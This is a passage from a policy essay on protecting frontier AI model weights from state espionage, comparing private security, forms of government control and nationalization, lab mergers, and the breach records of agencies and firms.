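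Classification comes closest to an exception. Under the executive order that has governed it since 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A lab's own discoveries don't normally qualify, so the harsher penalties for leaking classified information don't apply to them. But a government contract is enough to bring work under the order. Congress could also pass a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapon designs secret no matter who thinks of them, without buying any companies.

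So none of the measures strictly requires government ownership, though ownership might make labs more willing to use them. Companies underinvest in security partly because of the race that Aschenbrenner called a tragedy of the commons, and partly, as Nevo adds, because much of the damage from a theft falls on others. Public money or a binding rule could address both problems. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and rate legally enforced security standards highest for security, as the only approach suited to stopping hostile states. They rate voluntary cooperation lowest. These ratings are judgments based on interviews and on how rules work in industries such as nuclear power and health care, since nobody has tried any of this on a frontier lab.

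### What Anthropic will do alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited this conclusion and gave SL5 as an example of a goal that no company could promise to meet by itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace.

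The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong case that not even users backed by leading states could cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. It thinks this would probably take security at about SL4. Anthropic itself promises to work toward that goal by running ambitious research projects on defenses against the best-resourced attackers, logging all critical development work, and using AI to search the logs for spies and other threats. It doesn't promise that these defenses will work. It does promise to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors can show strong protections and it can't match them.

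Thiergart and colleagues recommend SL5 for much the same models. SL5 is designed to withstand attacks with about a hundred times the budget of those SL4 covers. Anthropic's lower level may partly reflect its view that a lab needn't defend against states that have joined a credible safety agreement. No such agreement exists, so for now Anthropic's reasoning seems to call for defenses against every capable state, and perhaps for more than SL4.

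Anthropic's policy is good evidence that competition holds security back, because Anthropic is describing its own behavior. This evidence supports common rules for all frontier labs. Anthropic thinks third parties overseeing every developer would work best, and it does not suggest that the government should own the developers.

### A national sprint to secure private labs

Nevo proposes that the government pay for and organize security at several private labs without taking them over. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years, and Nevo names an agency for almost every measure. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and deception, and labs would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would collect and share information on threats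 to AI. CISA and the agency that handles security clearances would develop a screening process for lab staff, perhaps with exemptions from employment law like those for nuclear plants.

The data centers would come in stages. After a feasibility study, the defense or energy department would build small pilot centers that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after its developer had trained it. Full-scale SL5 centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

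The government would own those centers and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo asks for government ownership only of these buildings, not of the AI labs. Several competing companies could use the centers, and the plan does not require the AI labs to merge.

Nevo wants to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to adopt it yet. Nevo argues that having the tools ready does not slow AI progress, which is true as long as nobody has to use them, but the tools also protect nothing until they are used. Someone would still have to decide when to start using them, and labs that fear falling behind would be tempted to delay. The sprint therefore needs a rule for which models must move into the secure centers, and when. Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be required, rewarded or voluntary.

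### Distillation, whoever owns the lab

Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, in which a developer copies a strong model's abilities by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The developer can do this through user accounts, without spies. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web.

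Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the things SL5 must protect, because a copier can train another model on them. Air-gapping a model keeps outsiders from querying it, but a model sold to the public has to answer their questions. The seller can ban suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer asks, and hide the model's written reasoning so that a copier has less to learn from. But a determined copier can open new accounts, and strict limits drive away honest customers.

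A government project that offered its models to the public would have the same problem. Either the government or a private lab could avoid it by keeping its models internal. The government's one advantage is that taxpayers could fund a model that earns nothing, while a company needs customers to pay for its chips. That advantage may shrink if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the value of the most advanced models comes increasingly from research they do inside the lab. Companies would then have their own reason not to release them.

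Distillation also gives the copier less than theft does. The copier can train a model to imitate the developer's answers, but it doesn't get the weights or training methods, and it still needs its own chips and engineers. It can also copy only models that the developer has released. A lab could therefore keep its unreleased models under SL5 protection and accept that rivals will learn from the ones it sells. Its lead would then depend partly on how long it waits before releasing each model.

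## Forms of government control, from contracts to ownership, and what each does for security

A government can control a frontier lab without owning it. The table lists eight forms of control, from least to most, and the measures from the draft SL5 standard that each would bring.

| Form | What the government gains | SL5 measures it would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | An early look at new models | None |
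| Security standards set by law | Power to inspect labs and penalize them | Whatever the law names, if a private company can lawfully do it |
| Defense contracts | Use of the models on agreed terms | Cleared staff and approved rooms, for the contract work |
| Models run inside classified facilities | Use of the models on secret data | Air gap, guards and cleared users, for that copy |
| Equity stakes | Dividends, perhaps votes or a veto | None |
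| Defense Production Act | First call on products, and reports from companies | Faster supply of chips and building materials |
| Government-owned site run by a contractor | Control of the site, the budget and the mission | Most building and staff measures, if the work is classified |
| Full takeover | Control of everything | None until the new owner changes the working rules |

### Voluntary review and the June 2 order

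President Trump set up the mildest form of government control in an executive order of June 2, 2026. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order gives the government no power to require a license through this process.

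One of the order's stated aims is to protect American inventions from theft, but the order does not require labs to secure their model weights. Its practical steps concern government networks, software flaws and criminals who use AI to hack. The government's own access to a model must meet confidentiality and insider-risk requirements, which is sensible because each new holder of a model gives thieves another opportunity to steal it.

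The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but thought it created significant machinery. The NSA's threshold may be the most useful part for security. Nevo's proposed sprint had no rule for which models must move into secure data centers, and Congress could base one on the NSA's list of covered models.

On June 5, Trump issued NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that made it policy to speed up the development and use of AI for national security. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the memorandum mainly concerns what the armed forces can do with AI and contains little about how labs should protect it.

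A week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to compel Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, on June 9. Forrest mentions news reports that a company and the government had found a way around some of those safeguards. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension was temporary, and in November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a successor, Fable 5.2, first.

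Officials could stop the sale of a private company's best model within days, without owning any of the company. But the directive governed who could use the models and did not make the weights harder to steal.

### Security standards and defense contracts

Congress could require labs to meet a security standard and have inspectors check that they do. Mitch and colleagues rated this approach highest, but Congress has passed no such law for AI labs. The closest working example is nuclear power, where private companies own most American power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies what kind of attackers each plant must be able to repel, and tests the plants with mock assaults at least every three years.

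However, the commission's rules do not require a plant's owner to defend against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. If Congress copied them for AI, labs would have to stop criminals and terrorists but not the attackers on whom the whole security argument rests. An SL5 law would have to require defense against those attackers too, and require the agencies to help vet staff.

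Defense contracts already impose some government security requirements on private companies. A contractor that handles classified information needs cleared facilities, cleared staff, and protection against control by foreign owners, and it must let the government inspect its security arrangements. But these rules protect only the information covered by the contract, so a lab could follow them fully and still keep its flagship model's weights on ordinary commercial servers.

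In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's model Claude became public. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms, then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, interprets the dispute as the start of a long negotiation over who controls the technology.

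The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic fought each in a different court:

- Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage them through it. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked this designation while the case continued. Lin found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, and that it had not shown how usage limits might lead to sabotage, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.
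- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets a company that the government excludes petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on March 9, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. On April 8 the court declined to pause the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

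As a result, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that spring, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. On August 28 a judge blocked the Pentagon's blacklist. Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still open.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about how the military could use the model, not about theft. By excluding Anthropic from its contracts, the Pentagon also gave up its usual way of bringing clearances and inspections into a company.

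### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A government can also bring a finished private model into its own classified buildings. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would run OpenAI's models on Venado, one of its supercomputers, and move it to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement, under which OpenAI worked with Microsoft on the installation and scientists at Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, share Venado.

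OpenAI representatives, with an armed escort, delivered the weights in locked metal briefcases that May (Keating, 2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 28 Venado was on a classified network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. The laboratory planned to use it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

The copy of OpenAI's o3 weights at Los Alamos gained the guards, closed network and cleared users that the lab already had to protect its nuclear secrets. But OpenAI went on selling o3 to the public and training new models in its own facilities, so a spy who wanted the weights or the training methods could target OpenAI instead. To protect them this way, the government would have to house every copy of the weights, and all the training, under the same protections.

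Moving even one machine, Venado, to the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects, according to Vox, and the laboratory planned two new computers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. jhallard expects a single model obtained by the government to fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter, so a classified facility needs a steady supply of new models from a willing company.

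### Government shares, and reasons to nationalize other than security

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, who agree on little, both proposed public ownership of AI companies. Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, take seats on the companies' boards and pay dividends to citizens. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, to make the public partners in the AI boom. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already been privately pitching a government stake.

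Neither proposal was aimed at espionage, and owning shares would not by itself prevent it. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat or any right to inside information, so the stake gave officials no new information about Intel's security. A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions, could do more if those decisions included security. Sanders's fund would have enough votes to press a lab toward SL5, but it would also exist to pay dividends, and security at that level would reduce them.

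Other calls for public control also don't depend on the security argument. Ackerman wants to take a weapon out of the hands of oligarchs. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for "public AI", meaning models that governments build as an alternative to corporate ones and that are accountable to voters. Public AI may even conflict with secrecy, since they want people to be able to see how the models work. All of these arguments would be just as strong if the labs were perfectly safe from Chinese spies.

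Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, thinks momentum is with the people who want to nationalize the labs, and he blames companies that boast of replacing workers with AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked nationalization because he fears a fusion of corporate and state power. If public anger over jobs leads to a takeover, the people involved may have no plan for protecting the weights.

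### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew most of it periodically. Three of its parts, or titles, remain:

- Title I lets the government put its own orders first and direct the allocation of scarce materials, services and facilities.
- Title III lets it make loans and purchases to expand production, and install equipment in privately owned plants.
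- Title VII, among other things, lets it demand information from companies.

The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, so the current act doesn't authorize the government to seize a lab.

All three titles of the Defense Production Act could help with security. Officials could use Title I to get chips and electrical equipment to a secure data center sooner, and Title III to help pay for one. President Biden used the information power in Title VII in an October 2023 order that told developers of the most powerful models to report, among other things, how they protected their weights. The order dealt more directly with the labs' security than the Pentagon's 2026 threat did, but it required only reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

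Whether the act can force a lab to change a model is disputed. jhallard points out that a version of Claude without its refusals doesn't exist until someone trains it, and that it is unclear whether the government can compel a company to make something new, even an ordinary product. A demand for better security would probably meet a similar objection, because the act mainly covers the supply of goods and services, and a lab that puts an air gap around its own research isn't supplying either.

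### Information that is secret from creation

The ordinary classification rules seldom cover a lab's own discoveries, whereas the Atomic Energy Act automatically restricts information on certain subjects. This "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. No official has to mark it secret. Under the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created a secret, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Someone who passes it on to help a foreign country can go to prison for life.

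Courts have never fully tested the rule. In 1979 the government won an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

The act does not cover AI in general, because training methods are not nuclear data, but it might cover a particular model. If a chatbot produced a usable nuclear weapon design, that text would fit the act's definition, and officials could argue that weights which reliably produce such designs fit it too. No court has ruled on this. Even if the argument succeeded, the act would not cover the secrets that matter most in a race with China, which concern how to train better models.

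A similar rule for AI would probably do more to protect algorithmic secrets than any other legal tool, but it would be much harder to apply than the original. Geoff Fairchild of Los Alamos's AI office told Vox that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days, whereas much of AI happens in the open. A born-secret rule would also bind a student who found a restricted method independently, and courts might well strike it down as a limit on free speech.

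A milder law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government keep a private inventor's patent application secret. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a university computer scientist, but withdrew it after protests. The act would do little at a lab, which can avoid it by never applying for a patent.

### Government-owned sites and full takeover

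Los Alamos is a model for an AI project. The government owns the site, and a company, Triad National Security, runs it under contract (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Triad employs the scientists, while the Energy Department sets the mission and can hire another contractor when the contract ends.

An AI project on such a site could use the site's guards, approved rooms and clearance system. It would also adopt the practice of limiting access among people on the site. When a Los Alamos team built an AI tool to search the laboratory's classified documents, it had to ensure that users had both the right clearance and a need to know. An AI project there would still face the same unsolved problems with chips and training data as a private lab.

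Fermilab has the same owner and the same kind of contract as Los Alamos, but it publishes its research openly. The two differ because Los Alamos does classified work and must follow the rules that come with it. This clean comparison indicates that government ownership by itself brings none of the SL5 measures.

A full takeover would put the lab's staff, chips and models under direct government command. It would probably require an act of Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment for property that the government takes, and the leading private labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars each. Google DeepMind is part of a far larger company.

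A government takeover would at first leave the same employees running the same code on the same chips, though some might quit. The government could then require security clearances, stop offering the AI to the public and accept the resulting losses, steps a private owner would resist. But a government in a hurry to beat China could also decide to delay security measures.

### Soft nationalization

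Some AI policy researchers expect government control to grow through many smaller measures, and call this "soft nationalization". A takeover would be expensive and face lawsuits, and officials fear it would slow the industry they are relying on to win the AI race. They can get most of what they want from contracts, export rules, reporting duties and board seats. So they respond to each alarming event with another such measure, and keep a takeover as a last resort.

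The events of 2026 fit this thesis well. Between February and October the government blacklisted a lab, threatened to use emergency production powers, set up a review of new models, forced two models off the market and discussed buying shares. Each step was easier than a takeover. Still, this evidence covers one year under one president, and a documented theft of weights could persuade Congress to move faster. Such steps can also end in something close to ownership. In a scenario by jhallard, government pressure scares off a lab's investors, and the government then guarantees the lab's debts in return for board seats.

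Under soft nationalization, officials choose controls to solve immediate problems, which in 2026 were mostly military use, public release and money. They could keep adding such controls for years and leave the labs about as easy to steal from as before.

The newest addition is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Force is supposed to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

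The Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. No findings appear to have come out by early December. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is a separate body, launched in November to keep "bad actors" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

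Two parts of the Force's work could affect theft. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches and hacks, which would give officials a better picture of attacks than they have now. Daws reports that Clayton may also let the industry form its own body to set safety and security standards. The labs would then write the rules that competition has so far discouraged them from adopting, and whether those rules helped would depend on who could punish a lab for breaking them.

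## Whether merging projects shrinks the target or concentrates it

None of the controls Washington used in 2026 reduced the number of frontier labs. Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge but never argued that merging would protect their secrets. Perhaps he thought this was obvious, since one project ought to be easier to guard than five.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if the United States merged all its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Their best guess, in what they called a rough research note, was that this would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They could not tell whether it would raise or lower the risk of theft.

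### Systems, people and buildings

A project's attack surface is everything an attacker could get in through, including people, machines, suppliers and buildings. Part of it grows with the number of projects. Five labs have five networks, five login systems and five security teams, and a bad mistake by any one of them may be enough to let an attacker in. A single project has one of each, and perhaps fewer different models to protect. On the forum LessWrong, where Davidson and Hadshar also posted their essay, one reader gave the example of engineers having to check one set of software libraries instead of three.

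The rest of the attack surface grows with total size. Hadshar imagined three labs with 100 employees each. If the government merged them and then poured in money to beat China, the new project might employ 1,000 people, giving a spy service 1,000 possible recruits instead of 300. The same reader thought a fair comparison should hold total resources fixed, and that merging would then probably shrink the attack surface. That seems right for a merger that only puts existing staff under one management, but most people who want a national project want a crash program, which would add staff.

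Headcount also doesn't show who knows what. The main research benefit of merging labs is that their scientists can pool their methods. A training trick that 50 people at one lab knew would then spread to colleagues from the other four, unless managers divided the staff into compartments and gave up part of that benefit. If the weaker labs were closed instead, their former employees would take what they knew to their next jobs, possibly abroad.

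A single project would have more to spend on security than any one lab, and closer ties to the government's security agencies. Forethought thinks its security would be stronger, other things equal. But the agencies can also offer private companies most of the same help, and Forethought expects that the government could provide strong security to several projects or require it of them. Companies would have large commercial reasons to comply, though inspectors might find compliance hard to check. Research could also make good security cheaper, which would help most if several labs each had to pay for it.

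### Stronger and earlier attacks

A single project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects it to provoke more serious and earlier attacks, leaving less time to prepare buildings and chips that can withstand state attackers. A merged project would be harder to steal from but would face more determined attackers, and Forethought found it unclear which effect is larger.

One reader objected that this compares a strong merged project with weaker separate ones. Spies want a model because of what it can do, so the incentive to steal two equally capable models is the same, and the better-guarded one is safer. If merging also produces capable models sooner, that effect should be counted separately. Davidson replied that if the American government pooled everything to build AGI, China would try much harder, even if private companies had already built equally capable models. China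 would conclude that AGI was what mattered and that the United States wanted to dominate. The reader found this plausible but said it wasn't really an incentive, since the prize hadn't changed, and the essay's wording was changed from "incentive" to "motivation".

I would put the disagreement this way: Davidson's effect is only as large as the effort China is currently holding back.

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China's leaders had not yet understood how valuable AI was, which would mean they could try much harder to get into American labs. If Harris and Harris are right that China already has access to every one of those labs, there is much less room for its efforts to increase.

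Another reader doubted that earlier attacks would do much damage, because early models are worth less to a thief. Hadshar partly agreed, but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

### Weaker thieves and China

Forethought concluded more firmly that merging would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. Making theft harder puts it beyond the reach of some criminal gangs and smaller states. The added difficulty deters China less because it is among the most capable attackers, and its race with the United States gives it more reason to persist.

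A reader pointed out that if a merger made the weights harder to steal, they would be harder for China to steal too. Hadshar agreed but replied that China also stood to lose more from a merger than other countries did. If the merger reduced China's chance of building AGI first by its own efforts, stealing the weights would become more attractive.

If this is right, merging helps least with the problem that motivates the case for a national project. Labs can also stop weaker thieves, such as criminal gangs and industrial spies, without merging. That takes security at RAND's SL3, which some labs are already close to.

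### The weakest lab

One critic wrote that with several projects, overall security "ends up being that of the weakest link". The critic added that more projects with the same capability means more people who can leak it, through careless talk or spying.

Aaron Scher, who later co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, illustrated the first point with numbers. A government project would probably prioritize security at least as much as the average company, but companies vary, and a thief can choose the least secure one. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against one central project. Against three separate labs at 50 percent each, the chance of at least one success is 87.5 percent. Dividing the effort among three labs might cut the chance against each to 33 percent, but the chance of at least one success would still be 70 percent. To reduce that to 50 percent, the chance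 against each lab would have to fall to about 21 percent.

Scher called these numbers made up. They also depend on the three labs' models being about equally good, which Scher thought unrealistic. The assumption that attackers must divide their effort may make separate labs look safer than they are. RAND estimated that the strongest intelligence services can run a handful of top-priority operations a year, which is enough to attack three or four labs without dividing their effort.

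In response to the weakest-link argument, Hadshar argued that several projects need only be secure enough, given the danger and how much risk people will accept, even if a single project would be more secure. Hadshar also expected that the government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5. On leaks, Hadshar doubted that a single project would have fewer people in total, for the reason already given.

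The estimate of two to five projects is a guess, and Forethought conceded that its authors were "not experts" on this question. The government already guards several nuclear weapons laboratories at once. But Mitch and colleagues found that the government's security testers were short of staff, and five labs would compete for the same few people. A merger would help more with a shortage of staff than with a shortage of money.

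### A worked example

These numbers are invented and serve only to separate the assumptions. Suppose each of four labs has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen over some period, while a merged project has a 35 percent chance because spies put more effort into targeting it.

If each of the four labs has an independent 20 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, so merging is clearly better.

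If all four labs share one weakness, such as a flaw in a chip they all use, a thief robs either all of them or none, depending on whether the thief can exploit it. The chance of a theft then stays at 20 percent, and merging makes things worse. Merging also makes things worse if only the leading lab's weights are worth stealing, because thefts from the other three then don't matter.

| Assumption about the four labs | Chance of a theft that matters | Merged project at 35 percent |
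|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each, independent | 59 percent | Better |
| 20 percent each, one shared weakness | 20 percent | Worse |
| 20 percent each, only the leader matters | 20 percent | Worse |
| Three labs at 10 percent, one at 50, independent | 64 percent | Better |
| 10 percent each, independent | 34 percent | About the same |

In the fourth row, the average lab is as safe as in the first, but one bad lab raises the total to 64 percent. Bringing that lab up to the standard of the others, as in the fifth row, lowers the total to about what a merger would achieve. So the weakest-link argument supports a minimum standard for every lab at least as well as it supports having only one lab.

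If each lab independently has a 20 percent chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is 74 percent with six labs and 36 percent with two, which is almost the same as for the merged project. Most of the benefit of merging would then come from going from six labs to two. Davidson later reached a similar position after considering races and concentrated power as well as theft, writing that two projects were probably better than one overall, and two probably better than six.

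The comparison depends on the 35 percent figure, and nobody has good evidence for that or any other value. The merged project would beat the separate labs in every row at 15 percent and lose in every row at 65 percent.

The example also treats all thefts as equal. A thief who robs one of four labs gets only that lab's weights and methods, while a thief who robs the merged project gets everything the country has. In the first row, a thief would get an average of 20 percent of the four labs' combined secrets, against 35 percent from the merged project, so merging is worse by this measure even there. Which measure is better depends on how much the labs' secrets overlap. If the four labs have nearly equivalent models, stealing one set of weights is almost as good as stealing all four. Training methods probably differ more from lab to lab, so a thief would learn more of them by robbing a merged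 project.

### Shared suppliers

Real labs' weaknesses are partly independent and partly shared, because the labs buy from many of the same companies. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP exploited this overlap through LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The group first tampered with Trivy, a security scanner made by another company. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the tampered version, which let the hackers slip code for stealing passwords and access keys into two releases of LiteLLM.

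Those releases were online for only about 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that they affected about 2,500 organizations, possibly including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). The estimate is a reconstruction of who was exposed, not a count of confirmed thefts.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). A second gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with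 Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The breach put the three labs' training methods at risk even if none of them had made a mistake.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October. Its developers had accidentally published a master key in May and deleted the file, but never cancelled the key. An attacker used it to release another password-stealing version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within hours the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Labs also share other kinds of supplier. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at those three companies involved the same outside testing firm.

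States use this method too. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software manages computer networks, and hid a back door in an update. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, and the Russians then chose a smaller group of valuable targets, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by GAO, Congress's auditor. The victims included at least nine federal agencies and more than 100 private companies, a committee chair said at a hearing, according to The Record's *Cybersecurity Failings Get Top Billing Among Lawmakers and Federal Watchdogs*.

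Shared suppliers weaken the case for merging, because they make it less likely that a thief who fails at one lab will succeed at another. The worked example can account for this by adding some chance that one shared flaw determines whether all four labs are breached, with breaches otherwise independent. Merging is then the better choice only if that chance is below about 62 percent. The true figure for frontier labs is unknown, but it is surely below 100 percent, since Google, for one, trains its models on chips of its own design.

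But shared suppliers also take away one advantage of having several labs, which is that a theft from one leaves the others' secrets safe. A spy service with a back door in a product that every lab uses could steal from all of them in the same week.

A merged project would have fewer suppliers to check, but it would still need some, and SolarWinds' government customers fared no better than its private ones. An air gap, or a rule that only reviewed and signed code may run, would help protect labs against malware like that in LiteLLM whether or not they merged. Neither measure would have protected the information Mercor kept on its own systems. A national project would have to trust an outside firm in the same way or directly hire the doctors, lawyers and other experts such firms supply.

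## The breach records of government agencies and large technology firms

A government project would protect frontier AI better only if the government keeps secrets better than companies do. Aschenbrenner conceded that the government's record was imperfect but did not pursue the point. Enough intrusions are now public to compare the government's record with the companies'.

This comparison covers only network break-ins by outsiders. It leaves out leaks by people who already had access, such as Edward Snowden, Chelsea Manning and the CIA engineer behind Vault 7, because stopping insiders takes different defenses.

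### Government agencies

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, held the files of people who had applied for security clearances. In March 2014 the government's cyber emergency team told OPM that someone was taking data out of its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and then expelled them. But a second intruder had logged in on May 7 with a contractor's credentials, and OPM did not notice them until April 2015, according to Krebs on Security (2016).

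The second intruder in the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach copied background files on 21.5 million people and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had misled the public about the damage. OPM's inspector general had been warning about its systems since at least 2005, SecurityWeek reported. Federal rules had long required two-factor authentication for remote logins, but OPM adopted it only in early 2015.

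The Office of Personnel Management breach matters more than most for AI because private labs need the government's help most with vetting staff. The stolen files listed applicants' debts, drug use and mental health treatment. The CIA withdrew officers from its Beijing embassy because China could now identify them by checking which supposed diplomats were missing from the files. A source in American intelligence asked Krebs on Security why nobody was asking whether the hackers could also have granted clearances to their own recruits. That question never got a good answer. The Defense Department took over most background investigations in 2019.

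In 2024 Chinese state hackers reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust, whose software the department used to support staff remotely. The U.S. Treasury Department (2024) told the Senate that the hackers used a stolen BeyondTrust key to access workstations and read unclassified documents. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* dates the intrusion from about September to December. Computing's *US Treasury Department discloses data breach linked to BeyondTrust* reports that BeyondTrust noticed a problem on December 2 and told the Treasury six days later. Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025) reports that the hackers got into the sanctions office, the committee that reviews foreign investment, and Secretary Janet Yellen's computer. Unclassified documents from those offices could still be very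 useful to Beijing.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. They installed a back door that gave them full access to the files without a password and breached at least two federal agencies, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) names two Chinese state groups among the attackers and a third China-based group that used the flaws to plant ransomware.

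One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The attacks had begun by July 7, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025), and researchers first spotted them on a large scale on July 18. Another victim was the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American warheads. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* quotes a report that the intruders there may have been Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals.

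In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that a Chinese front company had been breaking into American networks since 2018. Its hackers used flaws in Ivanti software to enter three Energy Department national laboratories in September 2024, according to *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026). But officials then retreated from their claims about hacked agencies, which iTnews' *US officials backpedal on claims that gov agencies were hacked* summed up as "Targets, not victims." It is therefore unclear how many agencies the group got into. Most of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories do open science, so even a confirmed breach of three might not have touched weapons work.

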